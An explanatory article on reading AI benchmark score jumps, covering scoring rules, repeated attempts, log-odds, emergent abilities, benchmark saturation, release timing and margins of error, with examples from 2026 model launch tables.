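# When a large jump in an AI benchmark score is evidence of a step change, and when it is not

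## What does a benchmark score report, and what would a step change be?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers has typically chosen the tasks and the metric as its shared framework for comparison. Companies publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, usually in a table beside the scores of older and competing models. Readers often interpret a gain of ten or more percentage points over the old score as a step change in capability, and tend to see a gain of one or two points as the usual pace of progress.

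### From one task to a score

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests whether AI models can use a computer as an office worker, researcher or designer would. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes one task in detail. A user who attended a conference and gave a talk at Stanford wants the travel costs reimbursed. The prompt, which is the text the model receives at the start, is a request to file a claim in an expense system. The receipts are in the user's mailbox, the charges are in a bank account, the rules are in a document already open on the screen, and the user's personal details are in an earlier claim.

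A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators place it in a harness to let it act. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which they test the model. The OSWorld 2.0 harness sends the model a screenshot, carries out the clicks, keystrokes or code that the model returns, waits three seconds and sends the next screenshot. It repeats this until the model stops or has used 500 steps. A model that works through tools in this way is called an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

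The attempt that XLANG Lab recorded took 493 steps across five applications. At step 9, the agent reached the account codes in the rules. At step 102, it opened a receipt that lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes above the total, any of which it could have copied by mistake. It found the employee number in the old claim at step 139, checked the charges against the bank records at step 249, wrote a small program to assemble three attachments, and submitted the claim at step 492.

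A program then compares the final state of the machine with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average, regardless of how the agent got there. Most of the checks are mechanical, but a second AI model judges matters such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. The expense claim earned 0.76 out of 1. It had a discrepancy in the location for the daily allowance and lacked a few of the supporting images.

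That 0.76 is a partial score. OSWorld 2.0 also has a binary score, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, so the same attempt earns zero. That strictness can be reasonable, since a finance office might well send such a claim back. But binary scoring gives the same mark to an agent that did most of the work and one that did none, which is why XLANG Lab added the partial score.

The benchmark score is the average over all the tasks. If $s_i$ is the score on task $i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

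$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

The rule for $s_i$ greatly affects $S$. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in XLANG Lab's June tests, scored 54.8% with partial scoring and 20.6% with binary scoring on the same runs.

### Points, proportions and repeated attempts

A difference between two percentage scores can be given in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two can give very different impressions. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch page for a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol, that the new model almost doubled its predecessor's success rate on ExploitGym, a test of turning software vulnerabilities into working attacks. With a two-hour limit, the rate rose from 15.1% to 24.9%, which is a gain of 9.8 points, or 65% in relative terms. If a model went from 80% to 89.8%, the same 9.8 points would be a relative gain of 12%, although the model would fail about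 half as often as before.

A score depends on the number of attempts as well as the unit. A model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may fail a task on one attempt and pass it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run several attempts, which they can summarise in more than one way. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all of them succeed, written pass^k, is $p^k$. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which has a 42% chance of succeeding on all of three attempts. By the same arithmetic, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

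Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic, because some are harder than others. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* gives both single-attempt and best-of-four scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it evidently kept failing many of the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its lead over Sol is 32 points on single attempts and about 31 on best-of-four, but comparing Astra's best-of-four score with Sol's single-attempt score would inflate the lead to 43 points.

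### A launch comparison

The same launch page compares two models on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, a difference of 6.9 points, or 10.5% in relative terms. In OpenAI's simulations of running time, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Most of what a reader needs to know before comparing the two scores is in the row label and the footnotes.

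| What the reader must know | What OpenAI states |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the models attempted | The release of 8 August 2026, limited to tasks that work without internet access |
| What the score counts | The partial score |
| How much reasoning the model did | The highest score at any effort setting |
| Where the model ran | OpenAI's research environment or its developer interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's |
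| Who ran the competitors | The benchmark's authors, for the Claude models |
| How many attempts each task had, and the margin of error | Nothing beside the scores |

The second row of the table is the easiest to overlook. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished tasks, but a newcomer could take it to mean that Astra completes nearly three tasks in four. It is given without a binary score, which counts only completed tasks. Steel.dev, a site that collects results on this benchmark, lists a run of GPT-5.6 Sol by Snorkel AI, a company that helped to create OSWorld 2.0. In that run, Sol's partial score was 62.7%, but it completed only 27.3% of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts binary scores for OSWorld 2.0, so its figures look far lower than OpenAI's because of the scoring method rather than any difference between the models.

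Scores also depend on the version of the test. OpenAI's July page reported 62.6% for Sol, before the August release of the benchmark changed tasks and grading. Sol's later score of 65.7% covers only the offline tasks. Anyone who compares Astra's score on the later page with Sol's on the July page will calculate a gain of ten points, but 3.1 of those points are the difference between Sol's two scores. OpenAI cautions readers of its safety evaluations that scores from outside a given table are generally not comparable with those in it, because graders, datasets and other details change over time.

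*Best Practice*, guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), says that outputs should always be scored the same way for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. By that standard, OpenAI's use of the maximum score at any effort setting gives a reasonable estimate of capability, though a customer who leaves the model on a default setting may see less. However, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that nonstandard prompting makes comparisons between models unreliable, and notes cases where independent testers measured lower scores than the developers had reported.

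### Frontier, trend and step change

OpenAI's row for OSWorld 2.0 also lists a score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, a model from its competitor Anthropic. Astra beat its own predecessor by 6.9 points, which measures OpenAI's progress since July. It beat Claude Opus 5, the best earlier model in the row, by only 2.4 points, which measures how far Astra moved the frontier, the best performance that any model has reached up to a given date.

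A trend is the line or curve that fits the best scores of successive models over time. Epoch AI, for example, fits one to its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In its data, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, a new record-setting model should score about 3.5 points higher than the last one if it arrives three months later, and about 7 points higher if it arrives six months later.

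A step change is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted for the model's release date. The release date matters as much as the size of the gain, because gaining ten points in a month is much faster progress than the same gain over a year. A benchmark score is only evidence of capability, so a jump in score may not be a step change.

Announcements use the phrase more freely. On its July page, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 with a step change in design judgment and supports this with example slides and interfaces, which have no trend line to break. The case for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to act in unfamiliar environments, is much stronger. Astra scored 99.9%, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which is behind the test, called the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model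 performance". However, OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings to match real-world use more closely. It adds that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. They probably account for little of Astra's 70-point lead over Opus 5, but measuring their effect would require running the older models under the same settings.

### Five explanations of a large gain

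A large gain on a benchmark can have five causes, and several can contribute to the same gain.

- Chance. The same model scores a little differently each time, and a different selection of tasks would have produced a different average.
- A change in the measurement. Someone altered the tasks, the grader, the harness or the effort setting between the two scores, as happened between Sol's 62.6% and its 65.7%.
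- A benchmark-specific gain. The model became better at this test without becoming equally better at the skill, perhaps because its training data contained the test's tasks or close equivalents. OpenAI took this possibility seriously for Astra's cybersecurity scores. Because exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have helped the model, the company built a further test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.
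- Ordinary progress. The model is more capable, by about as much as the trend predicted. On a fast-moving benchmark this can be a great deal: Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. At an even pace, a model arriving four months after the previous record would gain ten points without any break in the trend.
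- A real step. The model is more capable, by clearly more than the trend predicted.

Chance, changed test conditions and benchmark-specific gains can all make a score rise by more than the underlying skill. When the skill has improved, only a comparison with the earlier trend can show whether the improvement is ordinary progress or a step change. A score can also understate a model's skill. A harness poorly suited to a new model will lower its score and may hide a real step change.

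Developers have the most immediate use for the answer, since they decide when to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, while GPT-5.6 Sol had not. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with safeguards that make it refuse to write proof-of-concept attacks. It based its judgement on benchmark scores and other evidence, including expert tests of whether the model could break into hardened browsers and operating systems.

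Governments also act on such findings. Eriksson and colleagues explain that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act. In the United States, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol through a government access process, which it accepted as a short-term step but opposed making permanent. Forecasters extend the trend line to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability. They would have to redraw it after a real step change, but should not need to after a change of harness.

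Buyers have a narrower interest in benchmark scores. The US standards agency NIST expects evaluation reports to inform purchasing, and in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* it invited procurement specialists and business decision-makers to comment on its draft guidance. A firm that wants its expense claims filed needs to know how many will go through without a person correcting them, and has little need to know whether the model broke the trend. On OSWorld 2.0, the binary score is closer to measuring how many claims would go through uncorrected than the partial score in the launch table.

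## Why is a ten-point gain read as a step and a two-point gain as trend?

Most new models beat their predecessors by a few points on an established benchmark, so a two-point gain needs no special explanation. A gain of ten points or more is rare, which suggests a rare cause, and a step change is the first that comes to mind. This inference is reasonable, but how strongly a large gain supports it depends on how often step changes happen and how often models gain as much without one.

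### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of releases are step changes and the rest are ordinary. In this made-up example, ordinary releases gain 3 points on a benchmark on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of them gain between 0 and 6 points. Step changes gain 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Both kinds of gain follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

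Out of 1,000 releases, 950 are then ordinary and 50 are steps. About four of each gain 11 points, to the nearest point, so an 11-point gain is a step roughly half the time. About 126 ordinary releases gain 3 points, compared with fewer than one step.

The exact calculation uses Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds of a step before anyone has seen the score and multiplies them by a ratio that measures how much better the gain fits a step than an ordinary release:

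$$\frac{P(\text{step}\mid g)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid g)}=\frac{P(\text{step})}{P(\text{ordinary})}\times\frac{f_{\text{step}}(g)}{f_{\text{ordinary}}(g)}$$

Here $g$ is the gain and $f$ is the height of each bell curve at that gain. For 11 points, the ratio of the two heights is about 20.6, which raises the odds of a step from 1:19 to slightly better than even. For 3 points, the ratio is about 0.12, so a gain that small makes a step less likely.

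| Gain in points | Probability that the release is a step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 11 | 52% |
| 12 | 74% |
| 15 | 99% |

A gain of exactly ten points is still more likely to come from an ordinary release than from a step change. The probability of a step change rises from 8% at 8 points to 74% at 12 points, so a measurement error of two points in either direction could change the conclusion.

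The probability of a step also depends on the assumptions. An 11-point gain makes a step 17% likely if only 1% of releases are steps, and 84% likely if 20% are. The same gain is weaker evidence on a benchmark where ordinary gains vary more. If their standard deviation is 5 points, an 11-point gain raises the probability from 5% to only 16%. Such a gain is much less surprising on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores change quickly, than on a benchmark where they have barely moved.

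A large gain on a second benchmark can greatly strengthen the evidence for a step. If the model also gains 11 points on another test with the same statistics, and nothing except a possible step links the two gains, the ratio of 20.6 applies again and the probability of a step rises from 52% to 96%. The probability stays at 52% if the second test is so similar to the first that its result was bound to match. Most pairs of benchmarks fall between these two cases. Two coding tests, for example, may share a harness, a source of tasks or material in the training data.

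The example so far allows only two explanations for a gain, ordinary progress and a step. Suppose that another 5% of releases come with a change of harness that adds as much to the score as a step would. After the first 11-point gain, the chance of a step is then only 35%. A matching gain on an independent benchmark with an unchanged harness raises that chance to 92%, because a change of harness on one test can't explain a gain on the other.

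### Where the number ten comes from

This calculation gives no reason to choose ten points. The threshold appears to be a convention, a round number larger than most gains between releases. Safety frameworks have a more practical need for a threshold, because developers use them to decide when a new model differs enough from an older one to need new testing. The triggers in two prominent frameworks work differently.

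Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires a new risk analysis when the company publicly deploys a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy does not tie that judgement to a score. Its first version had more mechanical triggers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on a later revision, quotes a commitment to run tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic also promised tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It later extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

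Anthropic's current policy contains a number for something close to a step change, but it measures the speed of progress rather than points gained. One of the policy's risk thresholds covers AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if overall capabilities advanced, or seemed set to advance, at double the earlier rate, and if the automation of research could plausibly account for much of the speedup. Progress must be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

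Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they may define by time, training compute, development stage or the number of users with access. They may also class a new model as "similarly safe" to one they have already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together and can demonstrate the safety of the largest.

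That classification depends partly on benchmark scores, but its threshold is far lower than ten points. The new model must score no higher than the older model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Developers may disregard minor capability increases that do not materially raise the risk, and they must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. A two-point gain that a reader of a launch table would attribute to trend could therefore disqualify a model from this status.

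The difference makes sense because a needless round of tests takes time and money, while missing a rise in a dangerous capability could be much worse. If missing a step were 20 times as bad as testing for nothing, testing would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a step exceeded about 5%. In the worked example, a gain of about seven points would be enough to justify testing. A journalist or investor who wants to know whether a step has probably happened needs a higher threshold than a developer deciding whether to check.

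### Points are unequal

A threshold in percentage points assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale. An increase from 45% to 55% reduces a model's failures by less than a fifth, but an increase from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them. Log-odds take account of this. They are the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

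On this log-odds scale, the rise from 45% to 55% is a gain of 0.40, and the rise from 85% to 95% is a gain of 1.21, three times as large. The one-point rise from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.70, more than the ten-point rise from 45% to 55%. The next table shows how the same gain of 1.21 changes the scores of models with different starting scores.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
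| 5% | 15% | 10 |
| 45% | 73% | 28 |
| 85% | 95% | 10 |
| 95% | 98.5% | 3.5 |
| 98% | 99.4% | 1.4 |

By the ten-point rule, the first three rows would be step changes and the last two ordinary progress.

The simplest statistical model of a test gives a better reason to use log-odds than convenience. In this model, each task has a difficulty, each test-taker has an ability, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two through an S-shaped curve. A fixed rise in ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, however hard. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on scales for measuring AI, that this is essentially the mathematics of Elo ratings in chess, where a lead of 100 rating points gives about a 64% chance of winning at any level of play.

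But Lewis doubts that log-odds, or any other available scale, measure capability in equal units. The S-shaped curve is an assumption, and other curves fit benchmark data about as well while spacing the models differently. Even a perfect scale of success on maths questions would measure only the ability to answer them, which needn't be proportional to ability in maths. Practical value can also be concentrated at either end of the scale. An autopilot that makes the right correction 99% of the time is useless, and nearly all of its value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative, and further increases in its success rate would matter less.

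One of Lewis's examples shows how much the choice of scale can change how large a gain looks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was larger than all previous progress combined. Lewis also finds that every six points on METR's tests correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same upgrade is worth about eight points, too few to count as a step under the ten-point rule.

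Log-odds are also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score can move them a lot. On SRE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about the same number of points on single attempts as on the best of four, but in log-odds the lead was 1.76 on single attempts and 4.03 on the best of four. Much of the 4.03 comes from Astra's best-of-four score of 99.2%. If Astra had failed twice as many tasks, its score would have fallen by less than a point, but the lead would have shrunk to 3.33. Faulty questions can also distort log-odds, because they can put 100% out of reach. If 4% of a test's questions are unanswerable, a rise from 90% to 94% removes two thirds of the avoidable failures, and an uncorrected log-odds figure shows only half the gain that a corrected one would. Lewis notes that Epoch AI adjusts its calculations for such ceilings and for the points a model can earn by guessing.

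Log-odds are therefore best used as a check. A gain that looks large in both points and log-odds is a better candidate for a step than one that looks large on only one scale, though both scales depend on the same tasks.

### All-or-nothing scoring

All-or-nothing scoring can turn a small improvement into a large jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the model completes the task $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Raising per-step success by five points, from 90% to 95%, therefore raises the benchmark score by 24 points. Converting to log-odds doesn't remove the effect, since the same improvement is 0.75 for a single step and 1.40 for the whole task.

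The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, and their errors tend to cluster in the same tasks. But it does explain why benchmarks with long tasks can have steep stretches. Scores can also rise steeply when a benchmark's tasks are about equally difficult, because a model that becomes able to do one of them will soon be able to do most of the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains such jumps with a threshold. If a benchmark records only whether an underlying score has passed a fixed value, a smooth rise in that score can appear as a jump from zero to one.

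Researchers have argued over this effect since 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and said that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. On charts of accuracy against model size, scores stayed close to chance and then rose sharply.

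Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. They assumed that a model's probability of getting each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right rises smoothly with size. If an answer has $L$ tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly that probability raised to the power $L$, as in the example with 20 steps. They tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers jumped suddenly. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models, which had seemed completely unable to do the tasks, did better than chance.

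Schaeffer and colleagues also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match with the answer and one that gave credit only if the model put the highest probability on the correct option. The jumps for LaMDA, a Google model family, disappeared when they switched to a rule that uses the probability the model gave to each option. This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, but weaker evidence that it creates all of them.

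Jason Wei, lead author on the 2022 paper, answered in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. He gave the example of 15 + 23, to which the only useful answer is 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than -2.591, but partial credit for it would tell a user little. He also pointed to transcription into the phonetic alphabet, a task on which a smooth measure of error still had a sharp kink.

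Later experiments supported him on that second point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their benchmark results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of the 12 datasets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise by any amount. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical example of a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless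 it has a minimum number of layers.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained small models hundreds of times to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training examples. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a jump wherever models of neighbouring sizes happened to fall in different groups. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them. They found the same split in a small published language model after resetting part of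 it and retraining it 80 times, but they lacked the resources to repeat the experiment on large models.

The current compromise is that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, takes this position and reports sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out only some of the jumps.

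These experiments compared models of different sizes or at different stages of training, while a launch table compares commercial releases that differ in many ways at once. The same scoring problem applies to both. When a model's score on an all-or-nothing benchmark rises 24 points, from 12 to 36, its user gets three times as many finished tasks. A partial score on the same runs is the simplest way to investigate whether the underlying skill also improved faster than its trend. If the partial score rose by about its usual amount, the jump probably came from many small improvements that together were enough to complete more tasks.

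### Saturated benchmarks

Near the top of the scale, readers are more likely to mistake a step change for trend. A model that improves from 95% can gain at most five points, and fewer if some of the questions are faulty, so even a large advance can't meet the ten-point threshold.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this situation is in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They started with the benchmarks that large developers used in 61 reports published between January 2022 and November 2025, added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches, and kept 60 text benchmarks with enough current results. They define a benchmark as saturated if its results no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those models are approaching the highest attainable score. Models can also have similar low scores, perhaps because they all lack the same ability. They call this stagnation,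 and a better model could end it.

Their index of saturation compares the gap between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, with the standard error of that gap, which is the typical size of its chance error:

$$S_{\text{index}}=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance error, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger than chance error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

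The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate chance error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%, the index treats the test as having 20 questions and comes out at 0.86, which is high. With all 400 questions it would be 0.05, which is low. When the researchers used the full number of questions across their sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from most to least saturated remained similar. The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are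 saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The index was high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors in an analysis that considered many properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the chance error in the formula, which lowers the index. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether it matters.

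On a saturated benchmark, a gain of one or two points is weak evidence for or against a step. It may be chance, or it may be a large advance that the test has little room to show. In the worked example, a 2-point gain made a step very unlikely because steps on that benchmark gained 12 points on average. But where the best score is already 97%, steps and ordinary releases both gain a point or two, so the two bell curves almost coincide and the probability of a step stays near 5%. Evaluators need harder tasks to tell the two apart.

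### The time between releases

The worked example also left out the time between releases. Suppose the developer normally releases a model every two months, and its ordinary releases gain 3 points on average. If it now waits eight months, four releases' worth of ordinary progress will add an average of 12 points, with a standard deviation of 6 if the gains are independent. An 11-point gain is then slightly below the usual pace, and seeing it lowers the probability that a step occurred during those eight months from about 19% to about 6%. After a two-month wait, the same gain would have made a step 52% likely.

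Frequent releases have the opposite effect. If a developer makes a real 12-point advance in a month but releases it in four updates of 3 points each, every update looks ordinary. Lewis imagines a laboratory that has a far better model and can either release it all at once on 1 January 2027 or lead up to it with a hundred small upgrades. The final model and its date are the same in both cases, but the single release would look like a leap to anyone who compares each release with the one before. On a chart that ranks models in order, the single release moves the top rank up by one place, while the hundred upgrades look like an unprecedented burst of progress.

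Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's GPT series. Lewis recounts that an early paper on Epoch AI's capability index estimated the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as possibly twice that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. The researchers suggested that people were already used to much of the progress because notable models such as GPT-4o and o3 had appeared in between. They also warned that their estimates for the oldest models rested on sparse data, and Lewis thinks the sizes of such gaps depend mostly on the index's assumptions. Comparing a new model with the best one available shortly before it, and dividing the gain by the time between them, removes much of the effect of release schedules.

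## How large must a difference be to rule out chance?

In the worked example, an error of two points in a measured gain could change the conclusion about a step. Errors of that size are common. On a test with 198 questions, two equally capable models that score about 80% will differ by four points or more about one time in three. Evaluators who know where such errors come from can calculate how large they are likely to be.

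### Two sources of noise

Chance affects a score through the choice of tasks and through variation between runs. The choice of tasks counts as noise only if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond those tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy matters more here because a step change is a rise in capability.

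*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the typical chance error in each score is about five points.

### From a score to a margin of error

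Suppose a model attempts $n$ unrelated tasks once each, and has a chance $p$ of passing a task drawn at random. Each result is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, and the average result is $p$. A pass is $1-p$ away from that average and a failure is $p$ away, so the average squared distance, or variance, is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p).$$

Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

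$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This formula covers both sources of noise, because $p$ reflects the luck of the draw as well as the luck of the run. When two models' results are independent, their variances add up, so the difference between their scores has a larger standard error than either score:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With enough tasks, chance errors follow a bell curve, and 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors. The 95% margin is therefore 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. Two equally capable models would differ by more than this margin only one time in 20, and statisticians call a larger difference significant. The table gives the margins for two models that score near 80%.

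| Tasks | Standard error of each score | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 17.5 points |
| 198 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,507 | 1.0 points | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |

A ten-point gain on 40 tasks means four more tasks solved, which is well within the margin. A two-point gain is within the margin in every row. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

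GPT-6 Astra's lead of 2.4 points over Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 comes from 108 tasks at most. The pass-or-fail formula would give a margin of error of about 12 points. The real margin is smaller because partial scores vary less than pass-or-fail scores, but calculating it requires both models' scores on every task. For the lead to be significant, the gap between their scores would have to vary across tasks with a standard deviation below about 13 points out of 100, which means the two models would have to score nearly the same on almost every task.

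### Comparing models on the same tasks

The margins in the table are too wide if both models attempted the same tasks. A hard task tends to defeat both models and an easy one lets both pass, so an unlucky selection lowers both scores and partly cancels out of the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' task scores, then

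$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's work, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. In the row with 198 tasks, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the margin from 7.9 points to 6.6, a correlation of 0.5 to 5.6, and a correlation of 0.7 to 4.3.

When tasks are scored pass or fail, a paired comparison of two models depends only on the tasks where they disagree. Suppose an old model solves 158 of 198 tasks and a new one solves 170, a gain of 6.1 points. If the new model solved 22 tasks that the old one failed and failed 10 that the old one solved, the gain is $12/\sqrt{32}$, or 2.1 standard errors, which is significant. If those counts were 26 and 14, the gain would still be 6.1 points but only $12/\sqrt{40}$, or 1.9 standard errors, which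 is not significant.

Launch tables usually give only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score on many benchmarks. This matches a correlation of 0.5. The rule is less reliable on multiple-choice tests when models score close to random guessing, and Wang checked it only on tests that mark answers right or wrong.

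### Related questions

All these formulas assume that the tasks are unrelated. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's clustered standard errors allow for this by treating the test as a random sample of groups rather than of individual questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one.

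Clustering can change which of two gaps is significant. In an invented comparison by Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions, and its rival leads by 2.7 points on MGSM, a multilingual test with 2,500. Only the 2.5-point lead is significant, because MGSM consists of 250 questions, each asked in ten languages, so its 2,500 items are not independent.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates, using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51%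 of the time.

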